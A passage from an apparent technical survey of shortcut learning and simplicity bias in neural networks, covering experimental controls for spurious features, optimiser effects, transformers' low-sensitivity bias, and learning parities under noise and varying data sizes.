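If the core feature doesn't perfectly predict the label, a network's results need to be compared with those of the best possible classifier. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) do this for two correlated continuous features, where some use of the shortcut is optimal. They test each network on 900 inputs, which cover every combination of 30 evenly spaced values of each feature. They measure how much more closely the network's answers follow the shortcut than the core feature, subtract the same quantity for the optimal classifier, and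 count only the remainder as bias.

### Surface cues and unbalanced labels

A surface cue is an incidental property of the rendered input, such as its length, that predicts the label. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found one in logic puzzles that is particularly hard to remove. Each puzzle lists some facts and if-then rules in template English and asks whether a statement follows. The researchers generated some puzzles by choosing the facts and rules first and working out the answers, and others by choosing the answers first and adding facts and rules to match. Either method can produce every possible puzzle.

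On puzzles that needed six steps of reasoning, a BERT model trained on the rules-first data scored 95.5% on new rules-first puzzles and 57.3% on answers-first puzzles. The laws of logic were the same in both, so the model had learned something other than those laws. Part of the explanation is that adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer. The answer was "true" for 92.7% of the rules-first puzzles with 80 rules, so counting the rules was a good strategy.

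A cue like this shows up in a table of how often each label occurs at each value of the cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) tabulated this for phrases in a dataset of sentence pairs. The phrase "nobody is" appeared with a single label essentially every time in the original training data, and 50% of the time in the rebalanced test set. You can also train a small classifier on the suspected cue alone. If it beats chance, the cue helps predict the label.

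The usual control is to discard examples until the cue no longer predicts the label, but this can require drawing many extra examples. If the rarer label makes up a share m of the examples at some value of the cue, keeping equal numbers of both labels there without shrinking the dataset requires drawing 1/(2m) times as many examples. Zhang and colleagues drew 5.6 million puzzles to get 560,000 that were balanced for up to 80 rules. Training on these raised accuracy on the six-step answers-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the rule count was only part of the problem. Balancing several cues at once requires even more examples. At one setting, balancing the number of facts required 5.5 times as many puzzles, adding the average length of the rules raised this to 20 times, and adding the number of rules raised it to 55.6 times. Building the balance into the generator, as the coin toss in the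 recipe does, requires much less sampling.

Fixing one cue can also unbalance the labels. In the sentence-pair dataset, the added examples reduced one of the three labels to a sixth of the combined data, so a model that always gave one of the other two labels would score 41.7% instead of 33%. This can also happen with Boolean features. Suppose the spurious feature is 1 on three quarters of all strings, as a two-bit staircase is, and the experimenter mixes strings where the spurious and core features agree with strings where they disagree, at 90 to 10. The label is then 1 on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of examples, even though the core parity is balanced over all strings, and a network that always outputs 1 scores 70%. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, in a dataset of bird photographs, the larger class became another shortcut.

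Choosing the label by coin toss first prevents this imbalance, but the strings in a lopsided spurious block are then no longer uniformly random. The experimenter should also report the best constant answer's score alongside the network's.

### Test strings that appeared in training

There are about a million 20-bit strings, but a training run of 100,000 steps with 64 fresh strings per step draws 6.4 million. About 640,000 of these draws are conflict examples, and there are only 524,288 different conflict strings. By the end, the network has been trained on about 70% of the conflict strings with their correct labels.

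The problem is worse for the core block, which has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A training set of 20,000 examples contains each pattern about 20 times. A network could store the 1,024 answers in a lookup table and score 100% on conflict strings, even if none of the full strings appeared in training. Its answers would still depend on the core feature, but it would have memorized the parity of each pattern instead of learning to compute it.

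Holding out latent patterns before rendering them solves this problem. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses an artificial language with 100,000 possible five-word cores. It assigns 50,000 cores to training, 5,000 to validation and 5,000 to testing before turning each core into 20 different strings. Every word in a test string appears in training, but that combination of words does not appear there in any of its 20 versions. In the parity example, the experimenter could reserve 64 odd and 64 even core patterns for testing. A network that uses a lookup table would do well on the training patterns but score about 50% on the reserved ones.

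If the experimenter can't hold out patterns, a pure memoriser's score is a useful baseline. Paren's networks learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples, and there are 65,536 possible strings. About 11.5% of random test strings would have appeared in training, so a network that memorised its training examples and guessed on the rest would score about 56%. The networks scored 100%, which memorisation can't explain.

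### A third feature that nobody measured

On the conflict set, one feature is 0 and the other is 1, so every answer matches one of them, whatever the network is using. A network that copied filler bit 17 would score 50% there and look like a compromise between the two parities. It would also score 50% on examples where the features agree, which distinguishes it from a network that uses the parities.

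A third feature that correlates with the core feature is more dangerous. Suppose the grammar makes sentences one word longer whenever the core feature is present, in both training and test data. A network that only counts words then scores 100% on the conflict set, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it learned the core feature.

For short bit strings, a computer can check the data for every such feature by calculating the label's correlation with the parity of each of the 2²⁰ subsets of the 20 bits. With 20,000 examples, chance would produce correlations of up to about 0.035 among these million or so subsets, so an unplanned correlation of 0.1 would be easy to spot alongside the intended ones of 1 and 0.8.

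Sentences can't be checked exhaustively in this way, but two other controls help. One is to change a single thing at a time. Redrawing the filler, or replacing the core block with another of the same parity, should not change the answer of a network that computes the core parity, but flipping one core bit should reverse it. The other is to generate the test data by a different method, as Zhang and colleagues did, because accidental cues often differ between methods while the rule stays the same.

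Weak features can also combine into a strong one. A majority vote of five independent features that each match the label 60% of the time matches it 68% of the time. Paren's hierarchical datasets prevent this by making every weaker feature wrong whenever a stronger one is wrong. A majority vote is then wrong whenever the strongest feature is wrong, so it can't be more accurate than that feature.

### Too little training and too few runs

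If a network scores 0% on the conflict set, it may prefer the spurious feature, or it may not have learned the core feature yet. Training accuracy helps distinguish these cases. In the parity example, training accuracy of about 90% means the network still gets the conflict examples in its training data wrong, so further training could change its behaviour. If training accuracy is close to 100% but the network still gets new conflict examples wrong, it has memorised the exceptions and kept the spurious rule for everything else.

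Paren's results with a single 18-bit feature show both kinds of failure. With 2,400 training examples and 10,000 steps, a transformer overfitted, scoring 99.3% on the training set but only 53.7% on the test set. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it scored 50.6% in training and 50.1% on the test. Both scores reached 100% after 100,000 steps, so the network could learn the feature but needed more training.

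For a single-feature baseline, the experimenter first trains the same network with the agreement rate set to 50%, which makes the spurious bits useless for predicting the label but keeps the inputs the same length. If the network fails to learn the core parity even then, a run with both features can't reveal a preference. If it succeeds, the run with both features should last at least as long as the network took to learn. A second baseline uses the spurious parity as the label, to confirm that it is the easier feature to learn.

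The competition needs considerably more time than the baselines, because the shortcut can slow learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at 99% agreement. No finite run can prove that a network would never switch to the core feature, so the result should include the number of steps and how it compares with the baselines.

The experimenter then has to repeat the run with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Among the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained, accuracy on one of the 30 types of test sentence ranged from 4% to 76%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained language models to form questions and gave them a test on which a rule based on sentence structure scores 100% and one based on word order scores 0%. Three-layer models clustered around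 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. An average of 70% could mean that every model mixes the rules or that seven in ten have learned the right one, so it is better to plot every run.

The number of runs varies widely across these studies. Paren uses at least 5 per condition, Hermann and colleagues use 10, and Qiu and colleagues use 30 for their main comparisons. *Trapped by simplicity* uses 300, which differ in training settings as well as seeds. If 30% of seeds lead to the core rule, the chance that no run learns it is 17% with five runs, 3% with ten, and less than 0.1% with twenty.

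## Which feature a network learns when two predict the label

In 2020 two groups put an easy feature and a hard one into the same dataset and found that networks could ignore the hard one, even when it was the better predictor. In later experiments, networks often did learn the hard feature if the two features sometimes disagreed in training and training went on long enough. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which feature a network relies on.

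### Early evidence that networks ignore the harder feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used features that are positions on a number line. In their linear feature, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. In a five-slab feature, the classes alternate over five stretches of the line, so separating them takes four thresholds. One dataset contained one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly.

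To find out which features a network used, the researchers replaced a feature's value in each test example with a random draw from its usual values, which breaks the feature's link with the label. Randomizing the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomizing all the slab features at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide network ignored as many as 249 slab features. The networks were able to learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them from the same number of examples when the linear feature was absent.

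The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them scored 95.4% when it had only the photographs to learn from.

The networks still preferred the linear feature when relying on it lowered their accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative on 10% of examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab features that were always right. Six fully connected networks scored about 95% on the test set, and randomising the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong instead of using the slabs to classify them.

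Hermann and Lampinen found a similar trade-off with their 32-bit inputs. They trained a five-layer perceptron on 256 examples in which the exclusive-or feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and they varied the linear feature's accuracy from 50% to 100%. When the linear feature was a poor predictor, the network used the exclusive-or feature, which shows that it could learn it. But it already preferred the linear feature when that feature was right only 80% of the time, less often than the exclusive-or feature.

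They also looked for a way to predict the preference before training. In pictures of coloured, textured shapes, probes of untrained image networks recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly. When shape and texture both did, the networks favoured shape. The less favoured feature was sometimes harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

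In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) summarised the evidence as showing that networks learn "only the simplest" features that solve a task. They also noted that features had no general, rigorous definition, which is why this evidence came from partly artificial datasets.

### How a shortcut slows learning of the core feature

Qiu and colleagues tracked both features throughout training. Their main parity experiment matches the example in the previous section, with a ten-bit core parity, a four-bit spurious parity and 90% agreement. In the staircase version, the core feature uses 14 bits and the spurious one uses seven. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on newly drawn strings.

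They tested the network on strings where the two features are independent and measured the correlation between its answers and each feature. They then measured how long the network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy.

In the parity task, the network learned the spurious parity first and the core parity later. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Raising the agreement rate made little difference up to about 80%, but beyond that the delay grew quickly.

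This is partly because the spurious parity has a stronger gradient at the start of training. Qiu and colleagues extend the Fourier-gap calculation to two parities. For a 21-bit version of their task at 90% agreement, their formula gives a gap of 0.0044 between the gradients on spurious and irrelevant bits. The gap between core and irrelevant bits is 0.00027, about 16 times smaller.

The delay only becomes serious above 80% agreement. This head start doesn't explain that, because by the same formula the spurious gap is already larger at 53%. The smaller gradient left once the network has learned the spurious feature fits the pattern better. At 90% agreement, a network that knows only the spurious parity minimises its loss by giving the spurious answer a probability of 90%. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability the network gives the wrong label. That probability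 is 0.1 when the features agree and 0.9 when they conflict, so it averages 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A network that has learned nothing gives both labels a probability of 50%, so its average is 0.5. The core feature is therefore left with 0.18/0.5 = 36% of the gradient it would otherwise have.

The remaining share is 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the agreement rate. It is 96% at 60% agreement, 64% at 80%, 36% at 90% and 4% at 99%. The derivation assumes that one part of the network has completely learned the spurious feature and that the rest still outputs roughly zero, so it describes the start of learning the core feature better than the end.

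### Separate units and a shortcut that stays

The network learned the two features with mostly separate hidden units. Some units developed large weights on the spurious bits early and kept them. Others didn't respond to the spurious bits at first and gradually built up weights on the core bits.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the first group doesn't switch because once a unit's weights on the spurious bits are large enough, the core bits can no longer turn it on or off. The gradient on its core weights then averages to zero, so the unit can't start learning the core parity. They suggest that in a small network, the spurious feature might occupy so many units that the network never learns the core feature.

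Image networks showed a similar division, though it is harder to identify in them. In a dataset where landbirds usually appear in front of land and waterbirds in front of water, 135 units in the last hidden layer were important for recognising the bird, 72 for recognising the background, and only six for both.

The units for the spurious feature often remained after the network had learned the core feature. At about 60% agreement, the network gradually lost the spurious feature. At high agreement it kept the feature even after long training, and penalising large weights didn't remove it.

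The network continues to use the spurious feature because it still lowers the loss. Suppose the core units contribute a score of 5 towards the correct label, enough to classify every example correctly. If the spurious units add a score of 1.1 towards the label they predict, the total for the correct label is 6.1 when the features agree and 3.9 when they conflict. The network is still always right, but at 90% agreement its average loss falls from 0.0067 to 0.0040, because the extra confidence on most examples outweighs the lost confidence on the rest. At 60% agreement, the spurious score that minimizes the loss is only about 0.2, so the spurious units reduce the loss much less.

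### What decoded correlation measures

A network can therefore contain a feature that has little or no effect on its answers. To measure what a network contains, Qiu and colleagues freeze all layers except the last, then fit a new last layer to predict either the core or the spurious feature on balanced data. Their measure, the decoded correlation, is the correlation between the new layer's predictions and that feature on fresh examples.

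Accuracy on the conflict set measures which feature determines the network's answers, whereas decoded correlation measures how easily a new last layer could use a feature. These can differ widely. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained image networks on digits joined to photographs. The digit matched the label 95% of the time, and the photograph always did. The network trained with SGD scored 0.8% on the worst of the four partitions, so it almost never followed the photograph when the digit contradicted it. With a new last layer, the same network scored 71% on its worst partition.

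A high decoded correlation also doesn't prove that the network learned the feature in training. Hermann and Lampinen could decode their linear feature fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label, but could decode the exclusive-or reliably only when the network was using it. Decoded correlation is therefore more informative about hard features than easy ones, and experimenters should compare it with the score from an untrained network.

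### Why retraining only the last layer works

Replacing the last layer can also repair a network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson had shown that retraining only this layer on balanced data can greatly reduce reliance on spurious features. This works because the hidden layers already compute the core feature in separate units from the spurious ones, so the new layer can keep the core units and give the spurious ones almost no weight.

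Qiu and colleagues measured this directly by comparing the average last-layer weights on the two groups of units:

| Last layer | Parity: core | Parity: spurious | Staircase: core | Staircase: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

In the parity task, the core units had 1.6 times as much weight as the spurious units before retraining and 57 times as much after retraining on balanced data. Even retraining on the original data with a strong penalty on large weights raised the ratio to 3.6. The improvement in accuracy was greatest early in training, when the hidden layer had begun to represent the core feature but the network's answers still mostly followed the spurious one.

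Retraining can't help if the hidden layers never learned the core feature. It also works best with balanced data, so someone has to know what the spurious feature is and find examples where it fails.

### When early mistakes don't identify the conflict examples

Several other methods try to avoid this requirement by using the network's early mistakes. In Just Train Twice, for example, the experimenter trains a network briefly, assumes that the shortcut fails on the examples the network gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training. This works if the network learns the shortcut before it makes any progress on the core feature.

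The parity task meets that condition because knowing only some of the bits in a parity doesn't help predict it. In the staircase task, the network learns the simple parts of both features at the same time, so an early mistake may only mean that the example depends on a later step of the core staircase.

Qiu and colleagues tested this with a 14-bit core staircase, a 10-bit spurious staircase and 60,000 training examples at 90% agreement. They scored each method's selection against the true conflict examples by dividing the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. For example, a method that selects ten examples, including five of the ten true conflict examples, scores 5/15, or 0.33. Every method scored below 0.5 on the staircases. After retraining with the best selection they could find, accuracy on the worst partition was still only 42%, which is below chance.

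The result was similar on a hard image task, where the core feature was cat or dog and the spurious feature was car or truck. Accuracy on the worst partition was 53%. The usual benchmarks for these methods have much easier shortcuts, such as the colour of a digit, so they tend to make the methods look more reliable than they are.

### The optimiser can change the preferred feature

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so features with strong gradients are learned faster. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each weight's step by an estimate of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. Weights with small gradients can then change almost as fast as weights with large ones.

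Vasudeva and colleagues compared the two optimisers on the Boolean data. The inputs had 50 bits, with an eight-bit staircase as the core feature and a single bit as the spurious one, at 90% agreement. They trained a three-layer network with each optimiser and compared the networks at a similar training loss. They also ran two image tasks: the digit-and-photograph task described above, and one in which the colour of a small patch matched the label on every training image but was wrong on the test images.

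| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean data: test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Boolean data: decoded core correlation | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Boolean data: decoded spurious correlation | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Digit and photograph: worst partition | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit and photograph: worst partition, new last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Digit with patch of the wrong colour: accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |

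On the Boolean data, SGD's 89.6% is about what a network would score by copying the spurious bit when that bit agrees with the label 90% of the time. Its decoded core correlation of 0.51 is less impressive given that always answering 1 would yield 0.27, since an eight-bit staircase equals 1 on 64% of random strings. Adam's lower decoded spurious correlation suggests that whether a network keeps a shortcut also depends on the optimiser.

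The comparison was made at a particular training loss, so it doesn't rule out that SGD would learn the core feature with longer training. Vasudeva and colleagues also proved what happens at the end of training for data in three clusters, where the best boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent converges to a straight boundary that uses only one of the two useful coordinates, while a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, converges to a bent boundary that uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and fixed output weights.

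A more recent experiment found the opposite ranking, so the earlier result is not enough to conclude that Adam protects against spurious features. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position always revealed the digit. They compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser designed for speed, which DeepSeek has used to train a large language model. Muon makes each update to a weight matrix equally large in every direction in which it changes the weights.

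At the original brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on digits without the pixel. On conflict images, where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the SGD network ended up following the digit more often and the Muon network the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD.

The proposed explanation is that SGD learns the strongest feature first, while Muon learns all features at once. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns a feature in time inversely proportional to the feature's strength, so a feature twice as strong takes half as long. A simplified version of Muon learns every feature at the same speed. SGD's order helps when the core feature is stronger than the shortcut and hurts when it is weaker.

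Simplicity bias is therefore a property of the whole training set-up, not just the network, because the same architecture trained on the same data can come to rely on different features under different optimisers. The word "simplicity" can also mislead. Brightening the pixel changes the feature's availability, meaning how easily a given network learns and uses it, but doesn't simplify the rule, which is still to check where the pixel is.

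But the optimiser doesn't always affect which feature a network learns. Shah and colleagues reported that networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature with every optimiser they tried. Their features differed much more in difficulty than a digit and a pixel do, which may be why changing the optimiser had no effect. Anyone making a claim about an architecture should at least repeat the experiment with a second optimiser and with more than one strength for each feature.

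### Do networks use only the simplest feature?

The claim is most plausible when both features predict every training label. A network that has learned the easy feature makes no mistakes that the hard feature could correct, and its loss keeps falling as it becomes more confident.

But perfect agreement isn't enough for the claim to hold. The coloured patch matched every training label, yet even the SGD network scored 66.6% when the colour was wrong. A network that used only the patch would have scored 0%, so the SGD network must have used the digits as well. The complete neglect that Shah and colleagues observed seems to require a large difference in availability as well as perfect agreement.

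If the features sometimes disagree, the examples where they do keep training the network to use the core feature. This training signal is weak at 99% agreement, but it was enough for Qiu and colleagues' networks to learn the core feature. This also fits earlier work by Kalimeris and others, in which networks trained with SGD at first behaved like the best linear classifier and later improved by using more complex features.

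The amount of data matters as much as the length of training. Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature also had exceptions, yet their networks never learned the slabs. This is probably because those networks trained on a fixed set of examples and could memorise the exceptions, after which they had little training error left that learning the harder feature could reduce. Qiu and colleagues drew new strings throughout training, so memorising individual strings helped little. When they instead trained on a fixed set of 20,000 strings, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the result depended heavily on the starting weights.

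## How transformers' preference for simple functions responds to noise, data and training

Transformers favour functions whose output rarely changes when a single input bit flips. This low-sensitivity bias can help them learn a rule despite wrong labels, but it can also make them less likely to learn a more complex rule. Input noise, the number of times a transformer trains on each example, and the training objective also affect whether it learns a complex rule.

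### Evidence for the low-sensitivity bias

Much of the evidence comes from comparisons with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and update a running memory. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* first examined untrained networks with random weights, each of which computes some function of a bit string. A function's sensitivity is how often flipping a random input bit changes its output, which would be about half the time if all functions were equally likely. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while LSTMs tended to compute more sensitive ones. With the usual starting weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

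The difference remained after training. The researchers gave 1,000 random 40-bit strings random labels and trained both kinds of network until they fitted every label. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions. Since the labels followed no rule, this difference must come from how the networks label strings outside the training set.

The same researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 labelled 40-bit strings. Transformers learned the parity of four hidden positions but struggled to learn the parity of all 40 bits. LSTMs learned the full parity easily, but on the four-bit parity they memorised the training set and stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings. Transformers also learned the four-bit parity when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels,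 for example 90% with 10% noise, so they had not memorised the wrong labels.

The researchers say that the low-sensitivity bias doesn't directly explain transformers' success on sparse parity. They also found that the two architectures performed about equally well on similar tasks with inputs of varying length, and that transformers did not consistently converge to less sensitive functions on two datasets of film reviews. The evidence for the bias is therefore much stronger for bit strings of fixed length than for text.

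### Why sensitive functions are hard to reach

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* attributes the bias to where solutions lie among the possible weight settings. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit of a long input typically changes the average only slightly. To compute the parity of the whole input, the transformer has to turn this slight change into the opposite answer. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalisation, which rescales activations and can magnify small differences. But then a small change in the weights can also change the output drastically. The paper proves that, for long inputs, such solutions are sharp minima, meaning that the loss rises steeply when the weights move away from them.

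The accompanying experiments measured sharpness, which is how much a trained transformer's output changes when a little random noise is added to its weights. For the parity of the whole input, sharpness grew steadily with input length. For majority and for copying the first bit, it was far smaller and hardly grew. When transformers learned a 25-bit parity, the loss dropped at the same moment that sharpness jumped.

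Another experiment linked sharpness to the way transformers generalise. The researchers trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labelled by a random function. Across all 1,024 strings, the trained transformers computed a less sensitive function than the true one, especially when there were few training strings. The researchers then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, using either the true labels or the first transformer's answers. Those trained on the first transformer's answers reached flatter minima than those trained on the true labels, as the theory predicts.

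This theory also explains why writing out intermediate steps makes parity easier. Each step of a running parity depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so its sensitivity is 2 regardless of input length. Sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits in transformers that wrote out these steps.

The theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent will fail. But experiments suggest that the obstacle lies in training. Altabaa and colleagues point out that transformers which can't even fit their training data on full parity probably face an optimisation problem, not just a limit on what they can express. Kövér and colleagues found that the skew towards low sensitivity in randomly initialised transformers persisted after training.

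### Learning from inputs with flipped bits

*Trapped by simplicity*, from February 2026, tests whether transformers can also learn a rule under feature noise, where random flips change the input bits but not the label. The researchers trained the networks on noisy strings, then tested them on clean ones to see whether they had learned the true rule.

They used the majority of five bits in inputs of 20 or 40 bits, the majority of three bits in 50-bit inputs, and the parity of four bits in 20-bit inputs. The majority tasks had 2,000 training examples and the parity task had 5,000. For each task and flip rate, they trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs.

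On the majority tasks, even modest noise was enough for the median transformer to beat the best of the 300 LSTMs, with accuracy close to the theoretical limit. Parity was harder, and many transformer and LSTM runs failed. Some transformers learned it from noisy inputs, but the LSTMs almost never did, even though the two had done about equally well on clean inputs.

These results make transformers look better at overcoming input noise than they generally are. Parity and odd majority are both self-predicting, meaning that each remains the best predictor of its own labels under feature noise. A network will therefore move towards the true rule just by minimising its error on the noisy data.

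### Why the best rule for noisy data is usually simpler

The best prediction for a noisy string is a weighted vote among all the clean strings it could have come from, with more weight on those that need fewer flips. For a four-bit parity with a flip rate of 10%, noise leaves the parity unchanged 70% of the time. This holds for every string, so applying the true rule to the noisy string always gives the best prediction.

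For most functions, however, the vote changes the labels of some strings, as it did for 111 in the earlier example, where the label is 1 only when all three bits are 1. Changing isolated labels like this makes a function smoother and so usually lowers its sensitivity.

For a random function of n bits, each flip changes the answer half the time, so its average sensitivity is 0.5n. *Trapped by simplicity* derives the average sensitivity of the best noisy rule for large n and flip rate p:

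(n/π) × arccos[2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)]

At a flip rate of 10%, the fraction in square brackets is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, and the sensitivity is about 0.43n. The sensitivity falls to 0.34n at 20% and 0.24n at 30%.

The formula doesn't apply to functions of only a few bits. If the chance that no relevant bit has flipped is above one half, a string's own label always wins the vote. At a 10% flip rate, this holds for functions of up to six bits, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. The best rule for these functions therefore changes only at higher noise rates.

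The researchers tested this with 3,200 random juntas, each depending on five to seven of ten input bits. Flip rates ranged from 0 to 30%, and each network had 5,000 training examples. Transformers learned the true function only when it was about as sensitive as the best rule for noisy data and about as accurate on that data. Most juntas did not meet both conditions, and for these the transformers failed on clean strings despite near-optimal accuracy on noisy ones and little overfitting.

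This failure alone is weak evidence of a simplicity bias. Training rewarded the best noisy rule, so a network with no preference for simple functions should also learn it given enough data. The researchers note that the true rule tends to be least accurate on noisy data for the functions whose sensitivity falls most under noise. They also saved each network when its validation accuracy was highest, which would further favour the best noisy rule.

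### The trap function

To separate the two explanations, the researchers searched for a function whose true rule is more sensitive than the best noisy rule but almost as accurate on noisy data. They chose one that depends on eight of 14 bits and outputs 1 when exactly three or four of the eight are 1. At a flip rate of 20%, the best noisy rule also outputs 1 when exactly two are 1. The true rule has a calculated accuracy of 62.0% on noisy inputs and a sensitivity of 3.5, compared with 62.4% and 2.6 for the noisy rule.

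After training on 10,000 noisy examples, transformers moved towards the simpler rule. LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, but they did so because they memorised the training data. The result for transformers supports a simplicity bias but doesn't isolate it completely, since the simpler rule is also slightly more accurate. The two rules differ only on strings with exactly two ones, and about 52% of those have the label 1. A training set contains roughly 1,100 such strings, so chance alone would reverse this advantage in about one dataset in eight.

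The transformers could learn the true rule instead of the less sensitive one if the researchers added a sensitivity term to the loss. The paper is inconsistent about the sign of this term. According to the abstract, it penalises high-sensitivity solutions. According to the main text, it penalises low-sensitivity solutions and has the form −λI, where I is the sensitivity of the network's function and λ sets the strength of the term. The main text's version makes sense because training minimises the loss, so the minus sign rewards high sensitivity, and the true rule is the more sensitive of the two.

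The method worked only for a narrow range of λ, and it failed when the noisy rule was clearly more accurate. In one such test, the label was the majority of four bits, with ties counting as 1, and the flip rate was 32%. The best noisy rule in this case outputs 1 unless all four bits are 0, and it is 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the true rule. Transformers typically failed to learn the true rule at many values of λ. Rewarding sensitivity may determine which of two nearly equally accurate rules a transformer learns, but it is much less useful when the wrong rule clearly fits the training data better.

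### When more data gives a worse result

Noise can make a transformer miss a complex rule, and Paren's experiments from October 2026 show that having too many training examples for the number of steps can too. The experiments compare a small GPT-style transformer with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), each three layers deep. An 18-bit feature here is the parity of nine hidden positions.

Paren used two training budgets. The fixed budget was 10,000 steps of 256 examples each. The scaled budget was 1.25 steps per training example, so the network trained on each example about 320 times regardless of dataset size. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on a single 18-bit feature.

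| Training examples | Fixed budget: training | Fixed budget: test | Scaled budget: training | Scaled budget: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| New examples at every step | 50.0% | 50.0% | – | – |

Training accuracy shows that with training fixed at 10,000 steps, the transformer overfits 2,400 examples but is undertrained on 80,000. It can still learn the feature from the larger dataset, but needs more steps.

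In the table, the two budgets for 8,000 examples are identical, yet the test scores are 75.7% and 70.5%, so differences of about five points mean little here. Each score is an average over several runs, so about 76% could mean that half the runs learned the parity perfectly and the other half performed at chance.

The MLP made better use of additional data than the transformer did without extra training steps. Within 10,000 steps, it reliably learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer got worse in one comparison, when Paren doubled its width and training steps and raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, so it trained on each example about 21 times instead of 320.

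### Repetition and sampling bias

Paren concludes that more diverse data slow the transformer's training, based partly on results for a 22-bit parity feature under the scaled budget. Training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples, and 77.1% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. But test accuracy was higher with the larger dataset, at 70.2% compared with 59.7%. The higher training accuracy on the smaller dataset was therefore largely due to memorisation and doesn't show that the transformer was learning the parity faster.

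For a 12-bit feature, a dataset of 80,000 examples contains essentially all 4,096 possible strings, about 20 times each. After 10,000 steps on datasets of this size, the transformer averaged 97.5% on the test. When Paren drew new examples at every step, its accuracy stayed at 50%, although it would have seen each string about 625 times over the whole run. The number of different strings can't explain this gap, because it was practically the same in both cases. One remaining difference is that a fixed dataset contains some strings more often than others by chance, and this imbalance repeats on every pass.

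Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation of this kind in *Less Data, Faster Training*. They found that repeating a smaller dataset can speed up training on several algorithmic tasks, and they attribute this to sampling biases that help the network's layers grow at suitable rates. In a sample of N examples, a single bit typically has a chance correlation of about 1/√N with the label, which is 0.011 for 8,000 examples and 0.0035 for 80,000. For comparison, the gradient on each relevant weight in the earlier 51-bit parity example was only 0.0011. With new data, these correlations change from batch to batch and average out, but in a fixed dataset they keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

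It is still unclear when repetition helps. Liu and colleagues observed the speed-up with several architectures and optimisers, whereas Paren's MLP generally improved with more data. Paren found a compromise for the transformer, which trained on 8,000 examples for the first part of the 10,000 steps and on all 80,000 for the rest. The best of the three schedules tested used the small subset for 90% of the steps.

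### Noisy and competing parities

Paren also trained both networks on noisy parities that agreed with the label on 60% to 100% of examples, and tested them on noiseless data. Noise hurt the transformer relatively less than the MLP, which often overfitted, but longer features hurt the transformer more. Larger datasets widened both differences.

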